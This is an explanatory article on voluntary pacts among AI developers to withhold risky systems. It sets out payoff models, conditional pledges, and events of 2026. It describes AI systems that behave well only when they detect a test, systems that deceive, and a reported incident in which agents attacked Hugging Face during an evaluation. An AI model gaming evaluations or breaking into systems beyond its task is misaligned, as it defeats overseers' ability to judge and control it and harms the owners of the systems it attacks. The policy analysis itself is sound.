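# Voluntary agreements among AI developers to withhold risky systems

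## Withholding a risky AI system, alone or together

In a voluntary agreement to withhold risky AI systems, competing developers promise one another to keep back systems whose safety they doubt, though no law compels them to. The heads of several leading companies began to discuss such agreements in public in 2026. By then AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and in July a large group of them had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Whether rivals could make and keep such a promise depends on their incentives, their ability to check one another, and competition law.

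### Agents and doubtful alignment

The companies concerned are the frontier developers, which train AI systems at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 they include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, also called SpaceXAI. A company that stops improving its systems will eventually drop out of the group as others advance.

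Much of the worry concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines the core ability, "agentic planning", as using an internal model of how the world works to choose steps towards a goal, and then carrying out those steps. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a board game and plans its moves with it, meets this definition. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, because the model does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

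An agent is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend. A company can finish building an agent without knowing whether it is misaligned, because developers do not write an agent's aims into it by hand. They adjust a very large network until its behaviour scores well on the measures they have chosen. Carlsmith describes this as a search over systems that satisfy external criteria, without deep understanding of the systems or direct control of their objectives. An agent can therefore pass every test while its developer has only a partial idea of how it will behave in other situations.

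Carlsmith describes several ways good test results can mislead. Tests cover a sample of situations, and after release an agent meets others, sometimes with knowledge and abilities it lacked during testing. Developers who penalise a system for lying may train it to avoid only the lies they would detect. A capable system may also distinguish a test from real use and behave well only in the test.

He cites an experiment with digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, to show that this last failure requires little sophistication. The computer scientist Charles Ofria measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there, while copying as before outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to only sometimes perform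 the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test. The programs planned nothing, so the case is weak evidence about what an advanced agent would do. It is better evidence that a developer who keeps whatever passes a test will select systems that pass it, even if they behave differently outside it.

Deciding whether to withhold an agent is hard when it is useful and has behaved well in testing, but its developer still has doubts that further testing may not settle. The decision is easier when the agent is visibly misaligned, because that makes it a bad product. Nobody can sell a household robot that harms the family cat, for example.

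### Forms of restraint

Carlsmith treats deployment as the point at which a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions, though he notes that this transition is often gradual. External deployment is release to customers or the public, as when OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of users in September 2026. Internal deployment is use inside the company, for instance for research and coding. Its most consequential form is using AI to help build the next generation of AI, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says already happens at his company and across the industry.

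Withholding a system means not deploying it once it exists, while pausing means stopping its training or development, and a company can do either without the other. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on Astra for a little more than two weeks before its limited release. Restricting who could use the finished model was a partial form of withholding.

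In September, Musk also distinguished between developing AI systems and releasing them. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace and added, in Outlook India's paraphrase, that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold newly developed capabilities from the public.

An agreement to withhold a system would need to state whether it covers internal use, because internal use and public release carry different risks and different profits. A company that keeps an agent off the market but has it write the code for its next model has withheld it only from customers. A system kept in the laboratory can also have effects outside it. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for cases where a system breaks out of a training or test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it. In July, OpenAI's agents came close to this description when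 they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Restraint also differs by who takes part and on what terms. It is unilateral when one company holds back alone, as OpenAI did when it paused training. It is parallel when several companies hold back, each by its own decision. The nearest example from September is a pair of pledges about outside scrutiny. Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI then promised the same, with no contract between them. Neither pledge involves withholding a system, but a parallel hold would come about in the same way. Restraint is joint when it rests on an agreement. The limits on the rate of AI progress that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to set together would be an example, but no such limits exist.

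Some of the holds of 2026 were not voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic fully suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. These episodes are poor evidence of what companies would do by agreement, but they show that a frontier developer can take a model off the market for weeks and later restore it.

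### Why a company may deploy despite doubt

Carlsmith's report is the fullest statement of why doubt alone may not stop a release. He examines an argument with six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that plan as agents, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve.
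2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high-impact results (he suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
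6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022, though he called his figures subjective and highly unstable. The decision to deploy connects the third premise to the fourth. Carlsmith points out that a technology that is hard to make safe does not have to cause harm. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, for example, people would stop flying. Companies also have financial reasons to be careful. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

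He explains why developers might go ahead anyway by looking at what the decision-makers believe about the system and how they weigh the outcomes. Their beliefs may be wrong for the reasons already given. Against the risks, they weigh profit, power, prestige, the wish to cure diseases or solve other social problems, and the need to keep up with a competitor or forestall one. They may get some of these benefits even if the system is misaligned, because the harm may come later or on a scale the company expects to contain.

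The company also keeps the profit but bears only part of the harm. Economists call the harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality, and Carlsmith compares it to carbon emissions. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a release would earn a company $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the profit. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most 1 per cent of that, or $5 billion, and the release looks profitable. A cautious board with accurate beliefs could approve it by counting only its shareholders' losses.

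Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison with climate has limits. A large enough AI disaster would quickly harm the people who decided on the release, whereas emitters seldom suffer much from their own emissions. He replies that any single release may add only a little to the danger, so the personal risk seems tolerable each time, but these small risks add up across many releases and companies.

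Competition makes the problem worse. Time spent making a system safe is time not spent making it more capable, and a company that would have taken that time if its position were secure may cut it short when a rival is close behind. The rival then has reason to take more risk as well. Carlsmith also argues that as more companies become able to build such systems, the chance rises that at least one will be overconfident or careless, and the others must then either lower their own standards or let the least cautious company take the lead. This last argument assumes that "significant coordination" among the actors is absent. Agreements between developers are relevant because they are a form of coordination, which is one possible way to restrain deployment.

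Pharmaceutical companies compete hard and gain much from being first, yet their industry has not raced to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may explain why. He thinks that whether AI will resemble medicines or carbon emissions in this respect is an empirical question that abstract models cannot settle. The point about incentives holds for any harm that is large compared with what the developer would have to pay, including harms well short of the loss of human control, so it does not depend on his estimate of catastrophe.

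### The open letter of July 2026

Five years after Carlsmith's report, employees of frontier developers described the same pressure in a statement published on 28 July 2026. Pacing the Frontier (2026) warned that companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

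They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that this is a request to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down now. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps in deference to the regulatory climate.

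The initiative had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 a few days later, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026) reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. The signers' positions matter more than their number. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon all signed, so the list included senior leaders from four competing companies. However, everyone signed as an individual, and no company made a commitment.

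The statement is addressed to a government, but some signatories wanted the companies to move first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, even before the US government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found the same belief among industry leaders, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

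### Amodei's essay and the first replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan to act on the general wish in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

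By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained. He argued that researchers can learn in detail from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before systems reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger.

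The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives a team of independent assessors, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent, and he committed Anthropic to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
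- Democratic coordination. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some forms of this, he notes, are legally difficult and will need government support; he wants a waiver from antitrust law, the US name for competition law.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

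Anthropic's own commitment is fairly concrete. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* quotes Amodei's plan to give evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions "mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". His summary of the plan gives no comparable detail about coordination between companies, the part that could become an agreement to hold systems back.

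Altman and Musk both endorsed the essay on the day it appeared (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI, and promised evaluators the same kind of access. A day later he added that companies could begin this work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then made his remark about withholding capabilities. Musk had a commercial tie to Amodei, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity.

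Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed working through, and recalled his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed independent evaluation, provided that a handful of entities did not control the frontier. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, rejected the approach as "a cartel by any other name". In the replies that The Indian Express collected, only Altman committed to a step of Amodei's plan, with his promise on evaluators. None of these executives named a system that his company would withhold or a condition under which it would do so.

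## The payoffs of holding back when a rival may not

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of firms developing a dangerous technology, and infer that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same. Axios later described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma goes ahead even when it is certain that its rivals are holding back. Proof of its rivals' restraint could persuade a company with Hassabis's stated preference to stop.

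### A model with two companies

Suppose each of two companies has finished a system that it doubts is safe. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to deploy its system. The market is worth V, and the companies that deploy share it equally. Each deployment causes an accident with probability p, and an accident costs each company H, whoever caused it. If both withhold, they resolve their doubts and share the market later, and the wait costs each company c. In this model, a withheld system is harmless, so withholding must rule out internal use as well as release.

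Suppose also that the two systems have the same flaw. If the flaw is dangerous, one deployment is enough to cause the accident, so a second adds no risk. The table gives one company's expected payoff for each pair of choices, with V = 100, c = 10 and p = 0.1. The last column drops the assumption of a shared flaw. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

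| This company | Its rival | H = 400, shared flaw | H = 800, shared flaw | H = 800, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Deploys | Withholds | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Withholds | Deploys | −40 | −80 | −80 |
| Deploys | Deploys | 10 | −30 | −102 |

A company that expects its rival to withhold earns V/2 − c by withholding and V − pH by deploying. It therefore prefers to withhold when the expected loss, pH, exceeds V/2 + c, which is 60 in the illustration. The company deploys if H = 400, which makes the expected loss 40, and withholds if H = 800, which makes it 80.

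A company that expects its rival to deploy faces the same accident risk whether or not it deploys too. Its expected payoff is −pH if it withholds and −pH plus the value of half the market if it deploys, so it deploys however large H is.

With H = 400, then, deploying is the better choice in both cases. Both companies deploy and earn 10 each, although they would have earned 40 each by withholding. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With H = 800 each company wants to match the other, which makes it an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither company can gain by changing its choice alone: both withhold and earn 40, or both deploy and lose 30. (If pH is below c, here 10, the companies do better by both deploying, and a joint hold has no point for them.)

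In the assurance game, a company's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to withhold. If it puts that probability at q, withholding has an expected payoff of 40q − 80(1 − q), compared with 20q − 30(1 − q) for deploying. Withholding is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The general threshold is (V/2)/(pH − c), which falls as the expected loss pH rises. It is 50 per cent at H = 1,100 and 91 per cent at H = 650. The rival makes the same calculation, so each company also has to consider how confident the other is.

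At p = 0.1, the threshold of 60 requires H to exceed 600, six times the value of the whole market. A board that counts only its shareholders' limited losses could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even over a system that might do enormous damage to everyone else. The situation becomes an assurance game if the board thinks an accident is more likely, or if its leaders also count harm outside the company, including harm to themselves.

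### When each system adds its own risk

If the two systems fail independently and H is still 800, the chance of at least one accident when both companies deploy is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19. If the loss is counted only once even when both systems fail, each company's payoff is 50 − 0.19 × 800 = −102. A company that withholds while its rival deploys gets −80, as before. Withholding is now best whatever the rival does, so neither company needs any assurance about the other.

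A company that joins a rival that has already deployed gains half the market, worth 50, and loses H multiplied by the risk that its own deployment adds. If the systems share a flaw, the second deployment adds no risk, so joining is always the better choice. With independent flaws it adds 9 percentage points, an expected loss of 72 when H is 800. At that H, the game is an assurance game only if the second deployment adds less than 6.25 points, which requires the companies' systems to fail in much the same way. With fully independent risks and these values of V, c and p, no value of H produces an assurance game, because any H above 600 makes withholding the better reply to a rival that deploys.

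The prisoner's dilemma remains at H = 400 even with independence. If both companies deploy, each gets −26, which is still better than the −40 a company gets by withholding alone.

Whether frontier systems share flaws or fail independently is an empirical question. Developers' similar training methods make shared flaws plausible, as do the milder incidents at other companies that resembled the one at Hugging Face. An accident caused by one company's careless test environment is closer to the independent case. The distinction matters for an agreement because holding back alone is least useful when the flaw is shared. The rival's deployment exposes everyone to the danger anyway.

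### Factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the general form of this analysis. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They argued that responsible development, which includes testing and a willingness to delay a release, can become a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. Their payoff table has the same four outcomes as the one above, with no numbers attached. A company cooperates when its expected payoff from doing so, given its confidence in the other, exceeds its expected payoff from defecting. They derive five factors that make this more likely:

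- High trust: more confidence that the other will cooperate (q in the model above).
- Shared upside: a higher value for mutual cooperation (40 in the table).
- Low exposure: a smaller loss from cooperating alone (−80 when H is 800).
- Low advantage: a smaller gain from defecting while the other cooperates (60 when H is 400, 20 when H is 800).
- Shared downside: a worse result when both defect (10 when H is 400, −30 when H is 800 and the flaw is shared).

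Askell and colleagues call the factors highly interrelated. In the model, raising H from 400 to 800 lowers the payoffs of mutual deployment, withholding alone and deploying alone by 40 each. The first change favours restraint and the second works against it, so they cancel out. The third turns the dilemma into an assurance game, because deploying alone is now worth less than withholding together.

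They add that a first-mover advantage may not exist, because late entrants can often learn from the leader's work and catch up. The model, however, gives a sole deployer the whole market. If a company that withholds can instead return later and win a quarter of the market, then with H = 400 deploying alone is worth 75 − 40 = 35, which is less than the 40 from a joint hold. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even though the danger is unchanged, but each company would need to be about 83 per cent sure that the other will hold. Evidence on how fast customers switch is therefore as relevant as evidence on risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies which delay releases for further testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, but it does not estimate the loss.

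Askell and colleagues also argue that any change to payoffs or beliefs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Trust, for example, can solve only the stag hunt. At H = 800 with a shared flaw, a company will withhold once it is 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. At H = 400, even a company that is certain its rival will withhold earns 60 by deploying and 40 by withholding. The paper describes its one-shot analysis as more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish one another.

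### Knowing how close the rival is

Trust in this sense is a belief about what a rival will do. Companies also form beliefs about how capable a rival is, and knowing this can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, with all values between 0 and some maximum equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the teams' enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

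Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three states of knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster when the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent when everyone's is public. Public knowledge raises the risk here because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its safety until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further. But private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when enmity and maximum capability are both one half, with a risk of 78 per cent against 67 per cent. The teams are always safest when they know nobody's capability, though developers who test their models against the same benchmarks can hardly stay that ignorant.

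The result rests on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relaxed this assumption in a model of two states competing for a military technology. A higher score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead counts. At zero, the race is pure luck. At very high values, the model reproduces Armstrong and colleagues' result. In the case they plot, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge only once decisiveness passes about 6. Below that, cutting safety gives a state too little advantage to justify the risk, even against a close rival, and states that find they are far apart compete less.

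The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the benefit of knowing a rival's capabilities. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik shows the opposite effect, because the launch revealed a close rival and set off a race. These interpretations of history fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and do not test it.

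*Information in risky technology races*, a summary of work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, also reports what happens when the loser of the race contributes to the danger. Less capable states take more care, because their choices matter even if they lose. The leader takes less care, because it gets less of the benefit of its own caution. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. In the two-company model, by contrast, a second source of danger made withholding more attractive. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues divide responsibility for a given level of safety between the two states, whereas in the two-company model a second deployment adds to the existing danger.

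The effect of openness on an agreement to withhold systems therefore depends on what it reveals. Evidence that a rival is withholding its system raises q, which can only help in an assurance game. Evidence that the rival has an equally good system ready to release may help or harm, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

### Races that run over time

Developers race for years, and several models let the players respond to one another during the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes that players copy successful strategies instead of calculating the best one. Players race in pairs towards a large prize. Unsafe players avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast, but each risks a setback that wipes out its gains. Some players are always safe, some are never safe, and some start safe and then copy the other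 player's previous move.

When the prize is near, the outcome depends on the risk that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. With s = 1.5, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones if that risk is below 33 per cent, because moving 1.5 times as fast makes up for losing everything up to a third of the time. Above 78 per cent, players who imitate one another settle on safety. Han and colleagues call the range between those values the dilemma zone, where all would be better off safe but imitation drives them to be unsafe. They conclude that regulation helps only in this zone and could do harm below it. In their main model, a setback affects only the player who causes it, but they report that the results hold when the players share it.

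The 78 per cent threshold comes from asking whether safety does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the assurance game with H = 800, withholding does not do better against such a rival, because a company would need 71 per cent confidence that its rival will also withhold. Withholding does better only when H exceeds 1,100. Two companies in an assurance game may therefore drift towards deployment if each adopts what has worked for others, even though both would do best by withholding together.

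People drift in a similar way in the laboratory. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which runs the same game with language models as the players, describes the rules. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and the race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. At the end, a company that made unsafe choices may lose all its earnings. The experimenters set the maximum risk of this at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not to appetite for risk alone. But players who chose unsafe development risked only their own earnings, so the experiment is evidence about the pressure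 to keep up and tells us little about the shared danger that produces an assurance game.

Fudenberg and Koh's two 2026 models include that danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends all profits depends on how far the leader has gone. As long as the percentage gain in profit from a further advance exceeds the rate of disaster, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk overtakes the gain, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Restraint is therefore pointless early in the race, but later it needs only coordination. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk overtakes the gain.

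If each firm is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race endlessly. Faster detection can then make matters worse before it makes them better, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped instead of stopping first.

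In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from developing the technology, so firms that stop can keep selling what they have. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger can continue during a pause. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is harmless, and both face a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm is above that level. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern from which neither firm would gain by departing. When the risk is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a leading firm would hold back for its own sake and its rival can count on this.

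A shared flaw alone never guarantees restraint in the two-company table, because the table fixes the rival's choice in advance and leaves no time to react. The second model therefore gives more reason for hope. In that model, however, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A company that withholds a system from the public but keeps improving it internally would create this problem.

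Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two causes of racing, the prize and the shared danger. In his model, three developers divide their computing power among research, safety work and serving customers. If left to compete, they pass through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so most of the benefit requires a rule that binds all three.

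Gan finds that competition for the prize matters more than each developer ignoring part of the harm it causes. Removing the competition first closes over 90 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk. That figure falls to 69 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, and it also depends on the order in which he removes the two causes. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he set the strength of the competition so that the developers would devote half their computing power to research, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The result concerns the speed of research, so it applies to withholding only if a company that keeps back a finished system loses its place in the race.

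### When companies disagree about the risk

The models mostly assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real companies may not, which is a serious objection to describing them with any single game. Suppose both companies put H at 800 and their systems share a flaw, but one thinks an accident has a 10 per cent chance and the other thinks 5 per cent. The more worried company is in an assurance game. The other puts its expected loss from an accident at 40, as if H were 400, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will deploy whatever its rival does. If the worried company knows this, it will deploy too, because by its own estimates it would lose 30 by deploying and 80 by holding back. Askell and colleagues describe the same process, and add that the cautious company also expects greater harm if the less cautious one gets ahead.

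Differences of this size are easy to find. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 per cent thought such risks overstated. Company leaders' statements have been more alike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects statements in which Altman and Musk call advanced AI a threat to humanity's existence or to civilisation, and cites Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. These statements concern AI as a whole, not the release of one system, and even one leader's range may be too wide to show which game the companies face. In the two-company model with H = 300, a 10 per cent risk gives a prisoner's dilemma and a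 25 per cent risk gives an assurance game.

Some writers dispute the payoffs themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a payoff table in which racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. It then rejects this case, arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the gains, underestimate the danger to the racer and ignore that racing provokes others to race.

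Disagreement about the risk prevents a joint hold only when the companies' estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With H = 800 and a shared flaw, one company might put the risk at 8 per cent and the other at 20, and both would be in an assurance game. The less worried company would need to be 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold, while the other would need to be only 33 per cent sure. The less worried company therefore decides whether the hold succeeds, and evidence that raises its estimate does more for an agreement than further alarming the other.

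A company's public statements are weak evidence of which game it is in. In every column of the table, a company does better when its rival withholds, whatever it does itself, so it has a reason to say it would hold back if others did, even if it intends to deploy. Hassabis's answer in January and the endorsements of Amodei's essay in September are consistent with an assurance game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could have said the same things without giving anything up. An act that would hurt a company planning to deploy would be stronger evidence, as would signing a contract that penalises deployment and so changes the payoffs.

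## Conditional pledges and assurance contracts

A company that would hold back a risky system only if its rivals did can make a conditional pledge, which binds it only if other named companies hold back too. An assurance contract is also conditional, but it takes effect only when enough parties have signed, and a court or arbitrator can enforce it. In principle, both remove the risk of holding back alone, because a company that signs by itself owes nothing.

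### The terms a pledge needs

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on an internet forum, describes a conditional pledge for individual researchers rather than companies. Each signer would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer made the same promise. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests counting seven developers, two of them Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek). A website would check where each signer works and publish a running total for each developer, without naming the developers. It would keep signers' names secret until every developer's total reached N, because researchers could lose their jobs or US work visas by walking out, and may fear their employers' reaction to the signature alone. Signers could withdraw, and should if they changed employer.

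A pledge among companies needs the same terms. It has to name the companies that must join, define what each gives up, including whether the pledge covers internal use of a risky system, and set how many signatures bring it into force. Somebody other than the signers should declare when that happens, because a signer that wants to deploy has a reason to claim the condition has not been met. The pledge also needs an end date and a rule for what follows if a signer breaks it or a developer outside the pledge catches up. Without these, a company may be unable to estimate what it would lose by waiting, and may refuse to sign for that reason alone.

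### Signing when a court enforces the contract

Suppose the two companies in the payoff model are offered a contract that obliges both to withhold but takes effect only if both sign, and that both deploy without it. If the rival refuses, the contract is void and a company loses nothing by having signed. If the rival signs, signing earns the company 40, while refusing earns it 10 in the prisoner's dilemma (H = 400) and −30 in the assurance game (H = 800), because both then deploy. Signing is therefore at least as good as refusing in both games, whatever the rival does.

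An enforceable contract can work despite much of the disagreement about risk that can defeat an informal hold. A company earns V/2 − c under the contract and V/2 − pH if both companies deploy, so it gains by signing whenever its expected loss from an accident, pH, exceeds the cost of waiting, c. With H = 800 and c = 10, it gains if it estimates the risk at more than 1.25 per cent. Without a binding agreement, a company that puts the risk at 5 per cent would deploy whatever its rival did, but it would sign this contract.

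The contract can still fail even though both companies want it to succeed, because neither has a positive reason to sign if it expects the other to refuse. Economists have studied the same problem in funding public goods, such as street lights, which people can use whether or not they have paid. In *Provision of Public Goods*, Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989) studied a scheme in which contributors get their money back if the total falls short of the cost. They assumed that contributors know what the good is worth to one another, and they excluded outcomes in which anyone plays a strategy that is never better than another and sometimes worse, as refusing is here. In the remaining equilibria, the group funds the good whenever it is worth its cost.

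Alexander Tabarrok (1998) broke the tie in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* with a scheme in which an organiser pays a fixed sum to everyone who signed if too few others did. When the contract needs every signature, signing is then better than refusing even if the rival refuses. In theory everybody signs and the organiser never pays. A foundation or a government could make this offer to AI developers, but the sum would have to be modest. With H = 400, the two companies earn 80 between them if the contract succeeds and 20 if it fails, so a payment above 60 would tempt them to let it fail on purpose and split the money.

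### Signing without enforcement

Frontier developers have not announced any contract of this kind, and competition law may prevent courts from enforcing one. Without enforcement, both companies can sign and then deploy anyway. The pledge can still hold in the assurance game, where a company that breaks it while the other withholds earns 20 instead of 40. Signing helps there by making each company more confident that the other will withhold. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking the pledge earns 60 instead of 40, so signing gives neither company a reason to withhold.

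Crowdfunding avoids this problem because the platform secures each contribution in advance and passes the money on if the total reaches the goal, so contributors cannot back out later. A company's promise not to use a system cannot be secured this way, because the company still has the system on its own computers and has to keep choosing not to use it, perhaps under growing pressure from customers and investors.

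It could, however, deposit money as a bond and lose it by deploying during the hold. With H = 400, a bond above 20 outweighs the gain from cheating on a rival that withholds, which turns the dilemma into an assurance game. A bond above 50, or half the market, makes withholding better even against a rival that deploys. A bond of half the market is enough in every version of the model in which a joint hold is worthwhile. That would be an enormous deposit for a frontier developer, although a hold of a few weeks puts only part of the market at stake. Paying the forfeited bond to the betrayed rival would soften its loss but also give companies a reason to accuse one another falsely. A neutral judge would still have to establish that a deployment took place.

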